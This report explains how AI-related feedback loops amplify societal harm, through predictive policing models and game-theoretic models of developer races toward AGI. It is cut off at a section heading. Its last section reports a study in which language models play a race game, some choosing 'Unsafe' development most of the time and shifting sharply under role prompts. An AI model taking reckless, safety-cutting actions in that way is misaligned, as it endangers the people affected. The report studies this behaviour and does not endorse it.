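# Feedback loops through which AI systems harm society

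## What a feedback loop is and when it runs away

In a feedback loop, a change in something leads to further changes in that same thing. AI systems are part of many such loops. A news app recommends articles based on past clicks, readers click on what the app recommends, and those clicks shape the next recommendations. A police force sends patrols where its software forecasts crime, and the software uses the patrols' reports to make its next forecast. Some of these loops are harmless, and some correct mistakes. Others increase a harm with each cycle, so a small harm can grow into a large one that no single decision caused.

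Four mechanisms of this kind matter most for AI. In competitive dynamics, each actor takes less care or moves faster because its rivals do. In organisational failure, an organisation's routines wear down its safety margins without anyone deciding to reduce them. In epistemic degradation, a society becomes less able to form true and varied beliefs as people and AI systems learn from each other. In runaway optimisation, a system pursuing a measurable target, such as clicks, changes the world or itself in ways that intensify the pursuit. Published classifications of AI risk group the risks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, counts race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks. For each of the four mechanisms, it is useful to ask whether anyone has shown the whole loop or only one link of it, and whether the growth continues or levels off.

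This report is about societal harm, which Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the Individual*, separates from individual and collective harm and argues does not reduce to the other two. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) quotes Smuha's definition of harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match harms one person. If the software fails more often on one skin colour, the people who share it suffer a collective harm, roughly the sum of the individual ones. Societal harm reaches people whom the system never touched, as when AI damages elections, the rule of law or equality. *Collective societal risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), adds that such risks build up through repetition and scale and largely fall between the categories of existing European law.

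### Reinforcing loops, balancing loops and loop gain

A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the direction it began. For example, the more people have flu, the more people they infect. A balancing loop pushes back against a change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating off in a warm room. Engineers call these "positive" and "negative" feedback. The terms have caused some confusion because positive feedback may be disastrous, while negative feedback may act as a safeguard.

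Whether a reinforcing loop runs away depends on its loop gain, the fraction of a change that returns after one trip round the loop. If the loop gain is 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 returns as 0.5 after one trip, 0.25 after the next, and then 0.125. The total, including the original disturbance, approaches 2, so the loop doubles the disturbance but does not run away. In general, for a loop gain *f* below 1, the total effect of a disturbance of size 1 is 1/(1 − *f*).

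With a loop gain of 1.1 the returns grow instead: 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33. After ten trips the total is about 18.5, and after fifty it is nearly 1,300. The formula now gives −10, which is meaningless, because it assumes a resting point and there isn't one. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis written for earth scientists, points out that no real system grows like this indefinitely. Some other process eventually steps in, and a model that predicts endless growth has left that process out. (Roe calls *f* the "feedback factor" and keeps "gain" for the total, so the same word can mean two different numbers.)

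A loop gain of 0.9 multiplies a disturbance by 10, and 0.95 multiplies it by 20, so when the gain is near 1, a small error in measuring it becomes a large error in predicting the loop's effect. The gains of loops that act on the same quantity add up, which makes their combined effect easy to underestimate. In Roe's example, one loop alone would multiply a disturbance by 1.5 and another would double it. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6, so together the loops multiply the disturbance by 6. A balancing loop has a negative gain, and a gain of −4 cuts a disturbance to a fifth of its size.

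Delay is one of two complications that keep real loops from following this arithmetic for long. The systems analyst Donella Meadows describes a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so the bather swung between scalding and freezing. This was a balancing loop, but it failed to hold the temperature steady because each correction was based on a temperature that was already out of date. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the problem changes. If a problem doubles every month and the response takes three months, the problem will be eight times as large when the response arrives. Meadows warns that if damage becomes permanent beyond some threshold, too long a delay leads to overshoot and collapse.

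The other complication is saturation. Most quantities have a ceiling, and each further push does less as they near it, so the loop gain falls as the loop proceeds. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) note in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a strong enough reinforcing loop is certain to be unstable only in a linear system, where effects stay proportional to causes at any size. In a nonlinear system, saturation can make the loop settle.

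### Harms that are not runaway loops

Many serious harms involve no feedback loop. A wrongful arrest caused by a face-recognition error becomes part of one if the arrest enters the data from which the software next learns whom to suspect. Pagan and colleagues count retraining on new data as this kind of loop only if the model's decisions affect which data it receives, as when a lender learns only from the people it chose to lend to.

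A cascade spreads without feeding back into its cause. One faulty software update may stop a bank, then the shops that rely on the bank, then the shops' suppliers. The damage can be enormous, but it does not make the update any worse, and the cascade ends when there is nothing left for it to disrupt.

A bad but stable equilibrium is harder to tell from a runaway loop. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, where users who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed there. A loop produced that state and maintains it, but the harm has stopped growing. Slowing the loop at this point would achieve little; somebody has to move the system out of that equilibrium. Loops can also settle into a good state.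 In another of their simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interests, then used the clicks that followed to correct the error.

### A worked example: predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols. PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other forces adopted, borrows its model from seismology. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its own area for a while, as an earthquake raises the odds of aftershocks. The program uses only recorded crimes. Residents report some of these, and officers discover others on patrol, but officers can only discover crime in the places they visit.

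*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. The officer's chance of finding a crime there equals the district's true crime rate, and if the officer finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls therefore both records past crime and sets the odds for the next day's patrol.

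Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. A district with 60 per cent of the patrols yields, on average, 60 per cent of the new records, so it receives 60 per cent of the patrols again. The loop gain is exactly 1, and the urn does not drift towards an even split. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. An urn that begins with hundreds of each will stay close to its starting split, so any prejudice in the early records becomes permanent.

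If the true rates differ slightly, at 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4 per cent of them. But with 52.4 per cent of the visits and slightly more crime per visit, B produces 54.8 per cent of the new records. The urn shifts towards B, so B gets more patrols and then an even larger share of the next records. As long as both districts receive patrols, B's share of new records is higher than its share of old ones. Even with only 1 per cent of the patrols, B yields about 1.1 per cent of the new records, which is a loop gain of 1.1. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn ends with every patrol going to B. Growth stops only through saturation, when B's share reaches 100 per cent.

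That proof concerns the end state, which may be very far off because each new ball counts for less as the urn fills. Ignoring chance, an urn that started even would need A's count to multiply about 3.5 billion times before B held nine tenths of the balls. Real programs discard old records, though, which keeps the urn small and speeds up the drift. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which 1 per cent of the balls vanished each day, using crime rates estimated for two districts of Oakland, California. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending all patrols to the busier district, although an allocation matching the estimated rates would have sent 56.7 per cent there.

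Calls from residents add balls for both districts, wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, and residents report at the true rate, the runaway becomes a small, stable distortion. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives B 53.6 per cent of the patrols in the 10-against-11 case, where 52.4 would be right. These assumptions are generous, however, and when the same team simulated PredPol itself, even a large number of reported incidents did not seem to stop the runaway.

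Their correction discards 90 per cent of the crimes that officers discover in a district that receives 90 per cent of the patrols, and 10 per cent in a district that receives 10 per cent. If *x* is A's share of the patrols, then without the correction A gains balls in proportion to *x* times its crime rate, and B in proportion to (1 − *x*) times its own. With the correction, both crime rates are multiplied by the same number, *x*(1 − *x*), so only the true crime rates separate the districts. Patrols still affect the records, but they no longer favour the district with more patrols. A police force could filter its data this way without modifying the software. In the simulations, the corrected urn reached the right split, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. The correction depends on officers discovering crime at a rate that tracks the true crime rate, which Ensign and colleagues concede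 is doubtful.

The Oakland figures go back to a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's published algorithm on real police records of drug crime and compared the records with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another, picked at random, had 7, although the rates that Ensign and colleagues derived from those estimates differ by a factor of only 1.6. This is decent evidence that unequal policing or reporting leads to unequal records, but the study simulated the rest of the loop. As The Markup (2021) noted, it used none of the predictions that PredPol had actually issued to police. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac replied to critics that the loop would arise even if their estimates of drug use were wrong, provided that patrols find extra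 crime where the program sends them.

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of twenty small target areas, chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' areas, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. Mohler had helped to create the algorithm, though the random assignment of days somewhat reduces the risk that his involvement biased the result.

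The trial could hardly have detected a runaway loop. The program learned from burglaries and car thefts, mostly reported by victims, so arrests did not feed back into its data, and comparing alternating days cannot reveal a bias that builds up over years. Crime did fall by an average of 7.4 per cent on the algorithm's days at typical levels of patrolling, an effect the urn model leaves out. If patrols deter crime, fewer reports come in from the places they visit and the forecast there drops, which is a balancing loop inside the same system.

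The loop can also occur without AI. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) combined real crime records from Baltimore with simulated patrols over 300 days. Patrols became more concentrated under PredPol, and also under ordinary hot-spot policing, where a force maps recent crime. In some settings the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. Which neighbourhoods get the excess patrols depends on the records the loop starts from.

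### Why many reinforcing loops settle

According to the "filter bubble" theory of online news, recommendation software shows people more of what they already like, which narrows their tastes, which in turn narrows the recommendations. If nothing limited this loop, everyone should have become an extremist within a short time. Most people have not, though the software has been around for many years. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, argues that the loop may still be real and gives three reasons why it need not run away.

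Balancing loops operate alongside the reinforcing one. A reader who is shown only sport grows bored and clicks on something else, and the software starts showing less sport. Effects also level off. The first article on a subject may change a reader's mind, but the fiftieth adds little, and there is a limit to how extreme an attitude can become. The loop is also never isolated, since friends, editors and events influence the reader regardless of what they last clicked.

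This explains why the absence of catastrophe does not disprove a loop, but it cannot show where any particular loop will stop. Trilling accepts that some loops grow out of control, citing the role that researchers attribute to social media in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the January 2021 attack on the United States Capitol.

Meadows extends the argument beyond the media, saying that any system with an unchecked reinforcing loop eventually destroys itself, which is why few such systems are around to observe. This is less reassuring for new technologies, because their dangerous loops have not had time to destroy themselves. A loop may also stop at a bad point. An epidemic ends when people take precautions or when it runs out of people to infect. Eroding soil loses the plants that held it in place and so erodes faster, until farmers intervene or the erosion reaches bedrock.

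## Why competing developers may take less care: the argument and the models

The actors in competitive dynamics are mainly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, although some authors apply the same reasoning to states. The argument that these developers will hurry one another into danger has four premises:

1. Arriving first brings a prize, such as a dominant share of the market.
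2. Care costs speed, because a developer cannot use the same staff and computing power for safety work and for building a better model.
3. Much of the harm from an accident falls on others, so a developer that takes a risk bears only part of it.
4. Each developer speeds up when a rival does.

Without the fourth premise, developers would still move too fast, but there would be no loop. A simple game shows why. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes its payoffs to advocates of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. Two actors each decide whether to race. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing earns more points whether the rival races (2 instead of 0) or doesn't (4 instead of 3), so both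 race and end up worse off than if neither had. This equilibrium is stable, but it isn't a loop, because each would have raced anyway and neither races harder in response to the other.

The fourth premise adds the loop, whose strength depends on how sharply the developers react. A developer's reaction slope is how much it speeds up for each unit its rival speeds up. Suppose developers A and B both have a slope of 0.5, and B moves 10 people from safety testing to model building. A responds by moving 5, B then moves another 2.5, and A another 1.25. B's change returns to B through both reactions, so the loop gain is the product of the two slopes, 0.25. The moves keep shrinking, and in total B moves 13.3 people and A moves 6.7. Together they move 20, twice as many as B moved at first.

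Slopes of 1.1 and 1.0 give a loop gain of 1.1, so the race escalates until one developer has no safety staff left to move. Slopes of 1.5 and 0.4 give a gain of 0.6, so the race settles even though one developer overreacts. The same calculation applies when developers move staff back to safety testing. If both slopes are 0.5 and B moves 10 people back, A moves back 5.

Several researchers have modeled races between AI developers. The models derive each developer's reactions to its rivals from assumed payoffs, so they can show when a feedback loop would arise and how strong it would be, but not how real companies behave.

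### The original race model

Later modelling papers often refer back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so extra care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

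Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is above 1, the teams take full precautions.

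With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

These safety levels are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its level alone. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team trims its precautions in response to the others until they reach that point. With two teams, if one took full precautions, the other's best reply would be a safety level of 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, followed by 0.62 and 0.57, and later replies approach 0.5 in ever smaller steps. Two teams that began with no precautions would climb to the same point, by way of 0.33 and 0.44. Below 0.5, when one team cuts its safety level,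 the other responds with a cut one third as large, which gives a loop gain of about 0.11 (one third squared). The model therefore contains a feedback loop, but the loop settles at a safety level where the odds of disaster are even.

In this model, more information increases the risk of disaster. If both teams learn both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leading team can be careful only in proportion to its lead, which is often small. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals may cut corners if they discover that they are close, but they compete less if they discover that they are far apart. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads decide the race.

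### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

In the original model, winning never has negative value for a team, because the worst outcome is worth 0 to it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

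A made-up example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose that AGI built at the current pace has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that inflicts a loss of 100 on every firm, and a 60 per cent chance of earning its builder 50. The expected value of building it is then −10, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out faces an expected loss of 40 with no chance of the prize. A firm that joins an even race has a half chance of −10 and a half chance of −40, which averages −25, a smaller loss than staying out. The example ignores the extra danger that a second racer adds. Dziuda similarly argues, in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that the firms race because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not.

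When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that it lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical market size and raises it when there are more. With few competitors, extra resources may leave room for both speed and safety, so regulators would not necessarily reduce the risk by limiting every firm's resources.

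### How much of the haste comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the danger its speed creates for them. Gan (2026) separates these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while safety research always receives 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all three.

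Racing, the developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set one research share for all three, at the level best for their joint profit, would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. (Losses to the public do not enter the calculation, so even the common rule leaves out much of the harm to others.)

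To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay need only remove 0.25 per cent, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. A racing developer bears only a third of the loss its speed could cause, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 per cent. The additional 0.5 percentage points are the hazard externality, the effect of ignoring the danger to rivals. The delay also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

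Removing each force from the model gives four cases:

| Forces at work | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Neither the contest nor the externality produces much of a race alone. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every private gain from speed, including its gain in the contest, so the two forces multiply. This makes it hard to say how much of the risk the contest causes, because the answer depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent. The average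 over both orders is 65 per cent.

The direction of Gan's result seems more reliable than its size. Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had arrived at them by judgment. Gan then assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the contest's sensitivity to speed so that the model would produce that share. The contest's large part in the 8.3 per cent therefore follows largely from these choices, because the contest has to supply whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. Gan acknowledges this and also tries a lower risk. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no setting of the contest reproduces the assumed racing speed.

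If one of the three developers slows down alone by adopting the common-rule share, its rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 per cent. Each rival's cut is about 0.3 times the first developer's, including the rivals' reactions to each other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the common rule would achieve.

In the baseline, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint by one developer. When that developer drops back, the others have better odds of winning the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe, but an extra month's lead also shifts their odds by more. They slow down if the prize is large enough for the first effect to dominate, and speed up if it is smaller. In the baseline the two effects cancel exactly, so the loop gain near the racing equilibrium is zero. The gap between 18 and 69 months therefore comes from the prize and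 the ignored danger, not from escalation near that equilibrium. Bueno de Mesquita is more hopeful about restraint. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution.

Rules that require safety work reduce risk less than one might expect, because developers offset them. Gan calculates that if every developer had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, developers would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent by taking computing power away from serving customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54 per cent. The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments, also does not limit the speed of development, so it does not slow the race in this model.

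Complete openness would slow development. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would change everyone's arrival date and danger in the same proportion. Developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, even without one. In practice, companies publish findings late and withhold some. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

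### When restraint can hold

In Gan's model, developers pick one research share and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the most capable model is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The firms can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves by keeping level with safety research.

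Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the risk, expressed as a single rate. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so when both advance together, their profits grow at α − β. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together, so pacing cannot last. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so all-out racing cannot last. If the risk is between these two limits, either racing or pacing can last.

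In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will refuse to slow down. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends on what the leader expects its rival to do.

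In this middle range each firm does what it believes the other will do, so the fourth premise holds in a strong form. The loop can keep both firms cautious as firmly as it can keep them racing, and a race stops accelerating once both reach top speed. Secrecy makes caution more fragile. If firms develop models internally for some time before releasing them, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough. Faster safety research widens the range of conditions in which pacing can hold.

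In their slightly earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing the technology cannot resume. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the technology advances only a limited distance before both stop. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But quicker detection is not always better, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

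### Does the winner take everything?

According to Fudenberg and Koh, enough danger ends all-out racing, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that more danger makes things worse. In Tan's model, the first actor to deploy AGI gains decisive dominance and the second gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when an actor compares going first with going second, and the choice depends only on the advantage of going first. Tan calls the conditions in which actors deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the shared catastrophe gets larger.

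Tan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* disagree about whether holding back makes anyone safer. Tan assumes the rival will advance regardless, so waiting only lets the rival win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down keeps the most capable AI model from getting further ahead of safety research, and its rival may then slow down too. Tan also considers a contrasting model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when the rival's behaviour is still undecided.

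Tan's whole argument also depends on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and point out that without it the losers may catch up in time. A separate RAND report on when temporary leads become durable warns against overreacting to short-lived leads, but also against underestimating the conditions in which an early advantage lasts. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list some reasons why it might last: users supply data that improve a model and attract more users, better internal models help a company build its next model, and customers who have organised their work around one system find it costly to switch.

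Gan's model lies between these positions. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent when all three are level. The results depend heavily on this assumption, so the model's estimate of how dangerous the race is depends on how long a technological lead lasts. If the contest is half as decisive, capability research falls from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. If it is twice as decisive, capability research rises to its ceiling of 95 per cent.

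### Where the other premises can fail

Taking care often slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and adds that a race would divert time and resources from safety research. But slowing down helps only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. When Gan removes safety learning from the model, delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and there is no reason for even the common rule to slow anyone down. Advocates of racing, whose case Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present and then oppose, make the related argument that safety researchers may need more capable models to study, in which case slower AI progress would also slow safety research.

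The premise that harm falls on others is weakest for everyday failures. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's own reputation suffers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, each of which pays for the accidents it causes. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of its safety work. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, the main concern of the race argument, so it weakens that argument only for less severe harms.

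One developer's early release does not always push another to release early. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release a new AI system now or test it for another period. Releasing a system shows the market whether it is safe. If the two systems are alike and private testing is unreliable, a firm can wait and learn from its rival's release. The rival's early release then gives the firm a reason to wait, so the reaction slope is negative. Both firms may wait for the other to go first, even when releasing early together would maximise their joint profit. If a firm's own tests are more informative than watching its rival, it would learn little by waiting and could lose customers. The rival's release then gives the firm a stronger reason to release early too, a reaction that Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out".

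## How people and companies behave in an AI race

The race models assume that a developer becomes less careful when its rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people react this way. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The winner's prize was worth £2.

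### The game and its payoffs

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. Two Safe players get 1 point each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie get 50 each.

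Choosing Unsafe can hurt players only at the end of the race, and only if they win or tie. They may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of rounds has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

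Players who never change their choice would earn these amounts on average:

| Choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the 60 per cent level, two cautious players earn more than twice as much as two reckless ones. But a cautious player facing a reckless rival earns only 5.4, and would earn 27.2 by being reckless too. Small leads are very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103, because it turns a tie into a win with a 6.7 per cent risk of a setback.

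### What the players did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' taste for risky gambles would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for gambles did not predict how often they chose it.

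The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other traits. In the added group, 69 per cent of players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

In exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after these predictions had failed, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from the average of roughly 46 per cent to roughly 67 per cent.

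This is the closest thing to a measured reaction slope for an AI race. If the whole association were causal, the slope would be about 0.2. One player's Unsafe choice would raise the chance that the rival plays Unsafe in the next round by 20 percentage points, and the rival's response would raise the first player's chance by only 4 points in the round after that. A loop gain of 0.04 is far too small for a runaway. (This ignores any effect through race position, which lasts longer, since an Unsafe choice can leave the rival half a step behind for the rest of the race.)

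Even that slope is open to doubt. Exploratory analysis can find patterns that arose by chance, and only new data can show whether they hold. The slope also may not reflect the rival's influence. A habitually reckless player may provoke a rival into Unsafe choices and then carry on as before, so that the rival's recklessness precedes the player's own without causing it. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran a regression, registered in advance to test risk preferences, that allows some pairs to be riskier overall than others. In that regression, the effect of the rival's choice is less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory model, and its p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An experiment that set the rival's moves at random would show more clearly whether they affect the player's choices.

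The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. The effect applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048 versus 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The game also gives a trailing player an unusual reason to gamble, because losers never suffer a setback, whereas a catastrophe in a real AI race could hit them too.

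Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three risk levels, whereas the experiment found 64, 56 and 56 per cent. The model's predictions come close to those results only if players give little weight to earnings and often switch strategy at random.

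### The same game played by language models

In August 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han, as part of a larger team, gave the game to language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini models. Most of the models used a narrow range of strategies, while the humans used all eleven common patterns the team identified.

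The models differed in how they responded to a rival. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice and measured how heavily the program relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight for humans, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. It carried 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5, but that model was not reacting to its rival. It nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its moves matched those of its opponent, which was a copy of itself.

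Risk-taking did not rise steadily as competitors were added, although the original race model would suggest that it should. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. These were small trials, and adding players also changed the payoffs.

Pham and colleagues doubt that the models' choices reflect an understanding of the game. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. When the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the model's later choices depended on which letter stood for which action. The team did not give the newer models this test, so those models may understand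 the game better. But telling them to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised their share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results of a simulated race between such models may therefore reflect the prompts more than the effects of competition.

### Promises that depend on rivals

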